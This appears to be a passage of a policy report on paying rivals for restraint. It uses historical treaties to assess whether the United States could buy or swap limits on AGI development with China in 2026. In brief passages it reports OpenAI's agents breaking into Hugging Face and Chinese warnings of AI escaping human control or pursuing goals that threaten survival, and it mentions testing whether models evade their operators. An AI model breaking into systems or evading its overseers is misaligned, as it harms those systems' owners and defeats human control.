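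In July of that year the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, which acted for Canada, signed the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*. It banned hunting at sea, except by indigenous people in canoes. In return, the United States and Russia would each give 15% of the skins they took on land to Canada and another 15% to Japan. Japan would give 10% of the skins from its herd to each of the other three countries. The United States also advanced $200,000 each to Britain and Japan, and would recover the money from their shares of the skins.

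The hunters wanted sealskins as much as the owners of the islands did, but they would accept little to stop hunting at sea because it had become a poor way to get them. The owners could take young males on land without ruining the herd, so they could give away part of the harvest and still come out ahead. A party can therefore ask for little to give up an activity because it is badly placed to profit from it, even if it wants the product. The owners also had little reason to worry about paying for restraint that would have happened anyway, since the crews were still hunting.

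Every country with a fleet had to take part. The United States, Russia and Japan had signed a convention in 1897, but it needed Britain's consent and Britain disapproved, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*. The 1911 convention closed all four countries' ports to ships that hunted at sea and their markets to skins without an official mark. It lasted until Japan withdrew in 1941, and the herds recovered.

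The hunters were paid a share of the skins, so they gained from that recovery. If the American herd fell below 100,000, the United States could stop the harvest and owe them nothing. A believer could likewise offer a share of the benefits of its AGI, but a sceptic would place little value on it. In the illustration, 15% of a benefit of 100 is worth only 0.3 to a state that puts the chance of AGI at 2%, and that state wants at least 5. The offer would appeal far more to a state that expects AGI but also expects to lose the race. If that state put the chance of AGI at 50% and wanted at least 8, it would accept a 16% share, provided it trusted the winner to pay. The seal hunters needed less trust, because having more sealskins did not make a country harder to hold to its word.

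### Paying China and India to protect the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but China and India stayed out. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) reports that the two countries used only a small share of the world's CFCs, but that by 1989 China had twelve factories making them and India had four. The Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. Even if China, India, Indonesia and Brazil had kept to that timetable, the projected growth in their use would have doubled CFC production from its 1986 level.

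Chinese officials did not dispute the danger of ozone loss. A spokesman for the country's environment agency said that the Chinese, as a fifth of humanity, would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but that China would go on making the chemicals that damage it because the call for modernisation was irresistible. China and the rich countries could therefore agree about the facts and still differ in what they would give up.

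The parties to the Montreal Protocol met in London in June 1990 to strengthen it. Mostafa Tolba, head of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), told them there could be no meaningful Protocol without incentives for newly industrialising countries, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). The parties created a Multilateral Fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, in the words of UNEP's *Decision II/8*. Those costs included converting factories, buying patents and retraining workers.

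UNEP's *Terms of reference for the Interim Multilateral Fund* set the budget for 1991 to 1993 at $160 million, with up to $80 million more as other countries joined. The United States pledged a quarter of the $160 million, or about $13.3 million a year (UNEP, *Appendices to Decision II/8*). China joined on June 14, 1991, and India on June 19, 1992 (UNEP, *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements*, 2010). By December 1992 a British minister was calling it a $240 million fund in Parliament (Hansard, 1992), so the members had added the full $80 million.

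The first part of this history supports the objection. China and India valued ozone protection little compared with growth, so they stayed out of an agreement whose main reward was other countries' restraint. Payment then brought them in, as Barrett's theory of side payments predicts for countries with very different interests. The result was what this report calls mutual limits with a transfer, because the rich countries also gave up the chemicals, and on a faster schedule.

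The buyers got a good price because the rule covered only the sellers' extra costs. This kept the payments close to the lowest amount the sellers could accept and left most of the gain with the buyers. The buyers could insist on this rule partly because the Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Pfluger considers the payments the main reason China and India joined, but thinks later agreements will struggle to repeat the success without both payments and a threat of sanctions.

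A threat works by making the no-deal outcome worse. If the believer in the illustration could impose a penalty of 4 on a sceptic that refused to hold back, the lowest payment the sceptic would accept for restraint would fall from 5 to 1. The sceptic would also accept mutual limits without payment, since it would lose 2.6 by joining and 4 by refusing. But the believer would have to be willing to carry out the threat and accept any losses it suffered as a result.

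Money did not remove every obstacle. Two-thirds of India's users of the chemicals were in small or informal businesses that the government could barely identify. Indian officials feared depending on foreign companies for substitutes, and accepting money from rich countries angered a vocal minority who saw the Protocol as "green imperialism". The amended Protocol therefore provided for transfers of technology as well as money. China had fewer such worries, and its environment agency wanted the new authority that came with running the programme.

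The donors worried that the fund would set a precedent for other negotiations. One large contributor said at the London meeting that it should not, and the decision that created the fund included a clause to similar effect.

The first budget was also a poor guide to the eventual cost. The next two were $510 million and $540 million, according to the Multilateral Fund. By May 1997 the fund had allocated about $570 million, including almost $150 million for China, according to the US General Accounting Office's *International Environment*. In 2013 the fund agreed to pay China up to $385 million more to stop making HCFCs, a less harmful group of substitutes for CFCs, by 2030. China would also close factory capacity that was already idle, according to ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China’s Production of HCFCs* (2013). In 2023 the members agreed on a record budget of $1 billion, as Refindustry's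 *MOP 35 decides to replenish of the Multilateral Fund* reports. A state that pays for restraint on one generation of AI may face new bills as the technology changes.

Two features of the ozone deal would be hard to reproduce with AI. A country that gave up CFCs could still have refrigerators, because industry could make substitutes. Specialised AI might be an adequate substitute for a government that mainly wants better factories, but not for one that wants AGI. The donors also had little reason to fear a richer Chinese refrigerator industry, whereas a believer might see almost any payment as strengthening its rival.

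### Missile defences traded for missiles

When the United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969, both cared intensely about nuclear weapons, but they disagreed about which to limit first. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles, before discussing anything else. The United States also wanted to limit offensive missiles, which the Soviet Union was building rapidly.

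The talks were deadlocked for over a year. On May 20, 1971, President Nixon (1971) announced that the two governments would concentrate on an ABM agreement and agree on some offensive weapon limits at the same time. They signed both agreements on May 26, 1972. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* explains that the ABM Treaty allowed each country to defend only two areas. The treaty had no end date, while the other agreement froze certain offensive forces for five years, according to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*.

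This is the trade of complementary differences that Lax and Sebenius recommend, made between military rivals and without money. It also supports the claim that restraint is easier when a side places little value on what it gives up. Many Americans doubted that missile defence was worth having, and in 1969 the Senate kept the programme alive by a single vote. After the treaty, the United States turned out not to want what it had given up. It built only one site, in North Dakota, and Congress voted to close it in 1975, within months of its completion.

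The Soviet Union had good reason to make concessions, though, because the American programme was real and could have grown. If the Senate had cancelled it in 1969, the United States would have had less to trade. Nixon's officials used that argument to ask Congress for more money while the talks continued. Until its rival has signed, a government in their position has to keep paying for a programme it may not need.

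*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), by John Maurer, argues that policymakers usually pursue disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time, and that the ABM Treaty combined all three. American negotiators especially wanted to limit weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. A state may therefore value a limit because it restricts a rival's strength, whatever the state thinks of the weapon itself.

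The United States gave up little by signing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it placed a low value on missile defences at the time. That changed, and it withdrew in 2002 because its government wanted defences that the treaty forbade. The treaty had lasted thirty years, but for much of that time the United States had little wish to break it.

In a comparable exchange over AI, the sceptic would accept a ceiling on frontier training, which the believer wants more, in return for strict rules on hacking, which a sceptic worried about cyberattacks might want more.

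### A ban on weapons that neither superpower planned

The Seabed Arms Control Treaty, which governments began signing in February 1971, prohibits nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. Neither superpower had serious plans to put them there. Submarines, which the treaty did not restrict, could already carry nuclear missiles under the sea and were harder to find and attack than a fixed launcher would have been.

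The negotiators reached agreement partly by exempting something one side wanted to keep. The Soviet Union first proposed to ban all military uses of the seabed. The United States refused, because it relied on listening devices on the ocean floor to track Soviet submarines. The final treaty allows these devices.

In this report's notation, V was close to zero for both countries and the fixed cost was low, so they could easily swap limits. But q, the chance that either would have built the weapons without a deal, was also close to zero. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) leaves such cases out of its model because no deal is needed to restrain a state that would not arm anyway.

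The seabed treaty may still have some value as insurance. If a new design had made seabed missiles attractive, a government would have had to break a promise to build them. No such design seems to have tempted anyone, so nobody can tell how much the promise has mattered. The 2024 agreement between the United States and China to keep nuclear decisions in human hands may be useful in the same way, and its effect is just as hard to judge. A ceiling on frontier AI would be very different, because companies in both countries are already spending heavily on work it would forbid.

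### A biological weapons ban that only one side wanted to keep

In November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research on them to defence. His advisers saw little military use for weapons that act slowly and can spread unpredictably, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also worried that biological weapons could give poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people, so the United States had more to gain from a ban than from keeping its own biological weapons.

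The Biological Weapons Convention followed in April 1972. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

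Because the United States placed little value on the weapons, it gave up little through restraint and could easily sign the treaty. Its low valuation also helps explain why the treaty was weak. A state that sees little use in a weapon gains little from inspecting its rival's laboratories, and inspections would have exposed American drug companies and defence research. In the illustration, removing the fixed burden of inspections gives the sceptic a gain of 0.4 instead of a loss of 2.6, provided that the believer complies. The sceptic should sign if it thinks the chance of compliance is at least five in six. Removing inspections therefore brings in the sceptic but leaves the believer free to cheat.

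The United States could not easily threaten to resume its own programme either. It had already dismantled the weapons and thought they were of little use, much like the follower in Gan's model that cares too little about control to race. Some officials in the Soviet Union, which valued the weapons more, reportedly doubted that the renunciation was genuine and suspected that the Americans were continuing the work in secret.

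The two superpowers' roles were the reverse of those in the claim about paid restraint. The Soviet Union valued the weapons more, and it received no payment for giving them up. A large payment that depended on passing inspections might have changed its behaviour. The case is therefore stronger evidence against an unenforced swap than against a purchase.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues from such failures that hostile states will not limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals, and that the United States tends to keep to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The seabed and biological weapons treaties fit that view well. SALT I fits it less well, since both superpowers accepted limits on weapons that mattered to them, though they kept enough to destroy each other.

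### Why arms control is rare

States spent $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, about 2.2% of the world's output. Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals so seldom agree to save some of that money. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain it, because a state could always let its rival inspect more. They argue that inspections reveal more than whether a state is cheating. A deal needs enough transparency to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state could use what it learns to gain a military advantage. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the deal fails even though both sides would benefit from it.

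Their formulas show how valuation affects the first condition. Suppose a state has a 10% chance each month of secretly acquiring a new weapon. Trying costs 1, and having the weapon would leave it 30 better off than being punished for cheating. An attempt then offers an average gain of 0.1 × 30 − 1 = 2. If the agreement is worth 10 to the state, and ends as soon as its rival discovers the attempt or the finished weapon, then:

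- it complies if its rival would detect an unsuccessful attempt at least 11% of the time;
- if the weapon is worth 60, the required rate rises to 44%;
- if the weapon is worth less than 10, the state won't try, and no monitoring is needed.

On these numbers, which leave out the delay before any punishment, a sceptic may need less monitoring as well as a smaller payment. But the believer would have to know that the sceptic's interest really was low, and a cautious believer would monitor it as if it were high. If the agreement were worth 20 to the state in the first example, however, that state would comply without monitoring, because successful cheating would reveal itself and end the payments. The believer might therefore choose to pay well above the sceptic's minimum.

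A state may obstruct inspections even when it has nothing forbidden to hide. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and could have used what the inspectors learned. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A government with no AGI programme might also turn inspectors away to protect other secrets, and so convince its rival that it was racing to build AGI.

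Arms control between the world wars shows that the chance of agreement depends heavily on which weapons are to be limited. The great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They failed to limit military aircraft because civilian factories could quickly switch to making them. Coe and Vaynman explain SALT I the same way. Talks on a similar freeze failed in 1964, before satellites made it possible to count missiles without inspectors.

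In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed giving inspectors access to any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept this itself. American and Soviet officials eventually accepted a narrower plan, which gave inspectors access to one production plant and used a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of others.

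Frontier AI resembles warships in that large data centres are hard to hide, and aircraft in that a forbidden training run may look the same from outside as commercial computing. Inspectors who went inside could learn about a company's methods or its military customers. Coe and Vaynman note that governments between the wars could have made cheating easier to spot by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but at a huge cost to their economies. A cap on all large-scale computing would raise the same problem, especially for a government that cares little about AGI but a lot about ordinary uses of AI.

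### How much five cases can show

The agreements differ in more than valuations, and the ease of monitoring explains their results about as well.

| Agreement | How valuations differed | What each side gave | How governments could detect cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur seals, 1911 | Island owners gained more from healthy herds than crews did from hunting at sea | Shares of skins for an end to hunting at sea | Patrols and official marks on skins |
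| Ozone fund, 1990 | Rich countries gave ozone protection a higher priority than China and India did | Money and technology for a phase-out | Factory output and trade |
| SALT I, 1972 | Moscow put defensive limits first, while Washington also wanted offensive ones | One kind of limit for the other | Satellites |
| Seabed, 1971 | Neither superpower wanted the weapons | Matching promises | Observation at sea, with little to find |
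| Biological weapons, 1972 | Moscow saw more military use in them than Washington did | Matching promises | Intelligence only, against small and easily hidden laboratories |

The biological weapons ban combined unequal interest with almost no ability to detect cheating, so its failure doesn't show which problem mattered more. The fur seal and ozone agreements are similarly hard to interpret because they combined payment with good monitoring. Separating the effects of payment and monitoring would require cases in which one side paid well for restraint it could barely observe.

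Comparing the same countries before and after a change in terms is more informative. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until the other members offered to pay, and joined within two years of the offer. Their interests can't have changed much in that time. But scientific evidence of damage to the ozone layer was growing, and so were the trade risks of staying out, so the money can't fully explain why they joined.

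The choice of cases also makes agreement look easier than it is. Governments signed all five, so the sample leaves out bargains that failed because one side cared too little to negotiate. Coe and Vaynman reduce this problem by studying both failed and successful talks, in settings that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But their study tests a theory about monitoring and doesn't compare rivals who are equally interested in a weapon with rivals who aren't.

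Observers can also easily misjudge what a government valued. If a state gives up a weapon readily, they may infer that it had little interest in the weapon, then cite the case as proof that low interest makes restraint easy. The American debate over missile defence avoids this circularity because senators expressed their doubts before the treaty. Motives can still be disputed. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. If so, the two governments shared an interest in SALT that a comparison of their views on missiles would miss.

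The five cases show that states sometimes pay each other for restraint and that rivals can trade limits they rank differently, but not how often either approach works. No government in the five cases paid a military rival to give up something the rival barely wanted, so they don't provide the evidence that the claim about AGI needs.

Some states have agreed to limit weapons they wanted in return for economic benefits from a rival. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two nuclear reactors, and the deal collapsed within a decade. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions, and the United States withdrew three years later. A state that wanted the weapons less might have been easier to satisfy, but in Iran's case the side offering the benefits was the one that withdrew.

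## Applying the argument to the United States and China

The United States could secure Chinese restraint with a small concession only if China places a low value on building AGI and the United States places a high value on stopping it. Nobody has measured p, V or H for either government. The evidence from 2026 consists of speeches, policy documents and decisions about chips and models, which can suggest whether a quantity is high or low but sometimes conflict.

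### What Beijing would give up

In February 2026, Chan argued that Beijing is not racing towards AGI, based on its conduct as well as documents. He would expect a government sprinting towards AGI to import as many advanced Nvidia chips as it could, bring the country's computing power under central control, and stop companies from giving away their best models. Beijing was doing none of these at the time. It was weighing chip imports against the interests of Chinese chipmakers, leaving data centres in the hands of companies such as Alibaba, and promoting open-source models.

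In November, the evidence on chips still supported the same conclusion. Bessent said that China had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But a government that expected a long race would also want chips that its rival couldn't cut off. The small number of orders is therefore better evidence that China isn't rushing to build AGI than that it doesn't want to build it.

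Official vocabulary doesn't settle the question either, because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". Chan thinks official texts mostly use it that way. After the Politburo used the term at a 2023 meeting, an article in the *People's Daily* explained it as the opposite of specialised AI, which can do only particular tasks. But the article also described a system that generalises as people do, which is close to what many Americans mean by AGI.

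Party writers often present AI as a tool for industry. Yang Jianlei calls AI a new instrument of production in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of essays on 求是网, the website of the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*. Yang thinks global competition is moving from the size of models to their practical use, where China is strong. But Yang also regrets that China tends to follow paths others have opened, and wants it to lead.

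In ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, describes a more ambitious Xi, who sees AI as a rare chance to reshape the technological balance of power. Xi could believe that and still care little about AGI if he expects the shift to come from factories and robots. Under a ceiling on general models, China would then lose only what those models would have added to its factories and robots.

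### The laboratories and their government

The heads of Chinese laboratories sound much more like their American counterparts. In a 2025 speech, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the industry regarded AGI as a certainty and described it as the starting point for a superintelligence that improves itself. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic on self-improving systems. By November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, though Wu's speech doesn't fit that.

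China could therefore be a seller that asks little for a promise worth buying, but only if Beijing can stop its companies without losing too much. It has some of the regulatory tools to do so. According to Sheehan's (2026) commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, over the past four years China has introduced the world's most detailed AI regulations, including compulsory registration and testing of models, without dramatically slowing innovation.

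Those rules cover matters such as online content, labels on AI-generated material and companion chatbots. An order to stop building stronger models would be far more painful, and China's leaders have been courting the companies that would receive it. Xi met DeepSeek's founder in 2025, and Premier Li Qiang invited MiniMax's founder to a meeting in early 2026.

The political cost of such an order is part of k. Suppose this cost is 10 for a state that expects AGI but doesn't think it will be decisive. The lowest price the state would accept for its restraint rises from 8 to 18, still far below the 57 that the believer in the illustration would pay. But its loss from swapping limits grows from 3 to 13. If Chinese companies are hard to restrain, the case for mutual limits therefore weakens more than the case for payment.

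### What Beijing would gain from American restraint

Chinese officials publicly worry about AI, but often about different dangers from those that alarm American researchers. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six main risks, including one to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Chen puts social stability first and cyber threats second, and does not mention human extinction (Thorbecke, 2026, *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*). People can already make deepfakes with existing models, so a halt to American frontier training would do little to address his main worry, social stability, though it might do more about cyberattacks.

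Other Chinese statements come closer to the American fear of losing control. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic researchers describe. At the White House on September 24, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). He repeated this when he met Trump again in November.

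According to jacquesthibs, a mid-November article in *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But some readers may take the article as the journal's own view, and it does not call for slowing down AI development.

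A July commentary on the journal's website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026), had already asked who should take the blame if AI escapes control. Writing after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 钟 expressed alarm and blamed American inattention to safety, but rejected a halt to development and recommended faster governance instead.

The bargaining depends partly on whose laboratories the Chinese Communist Party fears. The Center for American Progress suspects that the Party sees the greatest danger in an American company rushing out a model under competitive pressure, because it thinks its own laboratories are under control. That fear would raise H without changing V. A sceptic that gives AGI a 2% chance would then need 130 extra units of fear to break even on a swap, compared with 65 if it distrusted its own laboratories equally.

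A state that expects AGI but doesn't think it decisive needs much less extra fear to break even on a swap. With p at 0.5 and V and H both at 10, it loses 3, so 6 extra units of fear are enough. If Beijing is such a state, even a modest belief in the dangers *Qiushi* described could make mutual limits worthwhile.

The foreign ministry's September statements suggest the opposite. On September 14 its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) says Beijing sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back, and ChinaTechNews reports that much of the Chinese public agrees.

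Beijing's suspicion that a deal would freeze the American lead is hard to reconcile with indifference, since a government that didn't care who was ahead would have little reason to mind. If Beijing does mind, its V may be well above 10, and each extra unit of V cancels a unit of H. With V at 50, for example, H would have to reach 56 before a swap was worth accepting.

The ministry's remarks are weaker evidence about H on its own. Beijing was responding to proposals under which China would slow down too, so it may have been objecting to its own restraint while seeing some benefit in America's. It also had a reason to sound uninterested, since a government that hopes for a concession does better if it seems not to want the deal.

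### Whether Washington would buy

Many Americans at AI companies resemble the believer in the illustration. More than 1,300 employees signed a letter urging the US government to back international efforts to pace automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. On September 12, Dario Amodei proposed a "speed limit" that the United States and China would both accept. Sam Altman asked the US government to help coordinate a slowdown and suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal. Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic that month, and Altman also scaled back development at OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

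These companies are proposing a swap in which they can offer their own restraint, but not tariff cuts or concessions over Taiwan. Amodei also opposes selling advanced chips to China, which rules out one of the most obvious transfers. Some observers doubt the companies' motives. Boris Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, called Amodei's letter self-serving and noted that it came as the American lead was shrinking.

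The US government could pay, but in September President Trump saw no reason to. He wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. On September 26 he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that people who wanted to slow AI down were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

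Bessent had instead blamed China's refusal to pause. A Chinese offer to pause could change American policy if that is Washington's real reason, but would not if Trump's is.

In the illustration, a leader that puts p at 0.5 and H at only 10 would offer at most 2 for its rival's restraint. All five kinds of state that care little about AGI would require at least 3. So if Trump described his government's view accurately, there is no bargaining range, however little Beijing wants AGI.

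Bessent sounded more worried in November, when he called Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks "dangerous". But he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence, and the Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions the same week. A government that can obstruct its rival on its own has less need to pay it for restraint. If the restrictions halved China's chance of success, the most the believer would pay would fall from 57 to 27.

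American policy at home suggests more fear than Trump's speeches do. The Center for American Progress reports that his administration has set up what amounts to a secret licensing system for frontier models. It used export controls to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. These measures cost American companies sales and apply less strictly to Chinese open-weight models, so the administration seems willing to give up something for safety, though it hasn't shown that it would concede anything to China.

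Trump's tone had also changed by November 20, when he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Yet the day before, at their meeting in Shenzhen, he had warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US government could offer concessions to get a deal, but it has not yet shown that it shares the beliefs about AGI of the company leaders who want one.

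### What the summits produced

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. AI came up each time.

| Month in 2026 | Outcome | What each side gives up | Kind of deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Agreement to set up a government dialogue on AI | Nothing | Neither a swap nor paid restraint |
| September | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Perhaps some information | Neither |
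| November | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Some freedom to automate its armed forces | A swap of limits on use |
| November | "Joint guardrails" | Not yet known | Too vague to classify |

In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and said the next exchange would take place by November. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the incident channel resembles a Cold War hotline, but that it isn't clear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump said he and Xi "didn't spend that much time talking about" AI.

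Neither country agreed to build anything more slowly. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The talks could still lower k slightly, because officials who already have a channel and a shared vocabulary would need less time to negotiate a later deal.

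The November understanding on military AI is closer to a swap, and it broadens the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. How much each side gives up depends on which of Bessent's phrases describes the understanding. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but also that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A promise about major actions, like the nuclear promise, requires almost no sacrifice and probably changes little. A promise about every decision could slow down drones and air defences, and the other side would struggle to check it. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and China's own record of the meeting is short.

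None of these outcomes included a known transfer, although the leaders had one available. The two countries have proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each other, and AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi may decide on them when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Negotiators could link those cuts to limits on AI. There is no public sign yet that they have, and Bessent presented the military understanding as unrelated to competition.

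### The case against an arms control deal

Some American analysts think that seeking a deal is a mistake. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat while American law forces American companies to comply, and because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They consider verification almost impossible because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no difference in the equipment.

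Beijing's behaviour in September fits the first reason poorly. A state that planned to cheat would bear only the fixed cost of a swap and would still benefit from its rival's restraint. In the illustration, cheating turns a loss of 3 into a gain of 2 for a state that thinks AGI won't be decisive. Such a state should have welcomed the slowdown American companies were proposing, but China's foreign ministry dismissed it. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that Beijing expected intrusive inspections, or never believed that Washington would hold back.

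China has campaigned for international AI rules. In 2025 it published a global plan for AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg see as a way for China to set rules in its own favour. They describe the proposals as calls for cooperation, shared technology and governance frameworks, which is different from asking for a limit on frontier models.

Their second reason would make China a promising partner if verification worked. A state that is behind and gains from a general slowdown has an H above its V, so it should want a swap and might even pay for one. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether inspectors could catch cheating. Gan's model suggests that they might not have to catch much of it, since a one-in-three chance of detection deterred a country with a strong interest in control. If Dodge and Hochberg are right that inspections would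 reveal almost nothing, inspectors could not achieve even that rate of detection.

They recommend denying China chips, chipmaking tools and talent instead. They admit that current enforcement has gaps, and cite a review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. They also cite estimates that America's hold over these inputs will last another five to ten years. If that hold will weaken, the United States could get better terms by bargaining while it still has something to withhold, so denial and bargaining are less opposed than they seem.

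### Working on safety in parallel

Sheehan also doubts binding agreements, but he proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own systems because it thinks its security requires this, whatever the other does. Talks would help both countries learn, for instance by sharing ways to test whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade its operators. They would also show each government how seriously the other takes a risk, so that neither assumes the worst. He thinks an exchange that made models 25% safer and only 2% more capable would be worth having, even with an adversary.

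This approach avoids both problems with unequal valuations, because neither government has to value the other's restraint or give anything in exchange for it. But it can't produce any restraint that a government wouldn't choose for itself. A country that saw little danger in frontier AI would do little about it, and Sheehan concedes that parallel work might not be enough.

He also opposes a trade in which China does more on safety and the United States loosens its chip controls. Safety is a complicated and changing problem, so he thinks a government that works on it only as a concession will do it badly. This argument is persuasive for research and testing, where results depend on effort that outsiders can't easily measure, but less so for a ceiling on training. If inspectors can check that a laboratory is keeping its data centre switched off, the laboratory is holding back just as much whether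 it does so for money or out of conviction.

Beijing may prefer narrow rules, which fall between parallel work and a ceiling. In its post before the September talks, China Central Television called for distinguishing real security threats from mere technological competition. It also proposed joint testing, and possibly regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Chen of The Asia Group expected the leaders to discuss ways to stop criminals and other non-state actors from using AI to attack financial systems or infrastructure.

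### Which kind of low interest fits Beijing

The table compares the evidence with the five positions that a state with little interest in AGI could hold.

| Position | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| (a) AGI is improbable | Official texts convey no expectation of AGI soon | *Qiushi* discusses an intelligence explosion, and local governments run AGI institutes |
| (b) AGI is likely, but China would lose the race | Dependence on foreign chips, and resentment of the American lead | Rejection of a slowdown, and confidence about catching up |
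| (c) AGI will come but not be decisive | Stress on applications, and no sign of a state-led sprint | Suspicion that a slowdown would preserve the American lead |
| (d) China can copy the leader cheaply | A record of catching up quickly in other industries | Calls to lead instead of follow, and fear of American accidents |
| (e) AGI is unwelcome in anyone's hands | Xi's language on human control, and worries about the regime | No official call to stop, and support for companies that pursue AGI |

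The view that AGI will come but won't be decisive fits best. It explains Beijing's emphasis on adoption, its patience over chips and its lack of alarm about short timelines, and it is compatible with real concern about accidents. It also partly overlaps with (d), because a country that expects to catch up quickly has less reason to think that arriving first will be decisive.

Beijing was fairly clearly not sprinting towards AGI in early 2026, since a sprint would have shown up in its policies on chips and data centres. It is much harder to tell whether Beijing thought AGI wouldn't be decisive, or wanted it badly but expected the race to take many years. In either case it would build up its own chip industry, promote applications in the meantime and resent a deal that froze the American lead. Chan's evidence also dates from before the Hugging Face attack and the *Qiushi* article, either of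 which could have changed minds in Beijing.

The difference would greatly affect how much a buyer has to offer. In the illustration, a state that doesn't think AGI will be decisive would accept as little as 8 for its restraint, while a patient racer that shared the believer's values would want at least 53.
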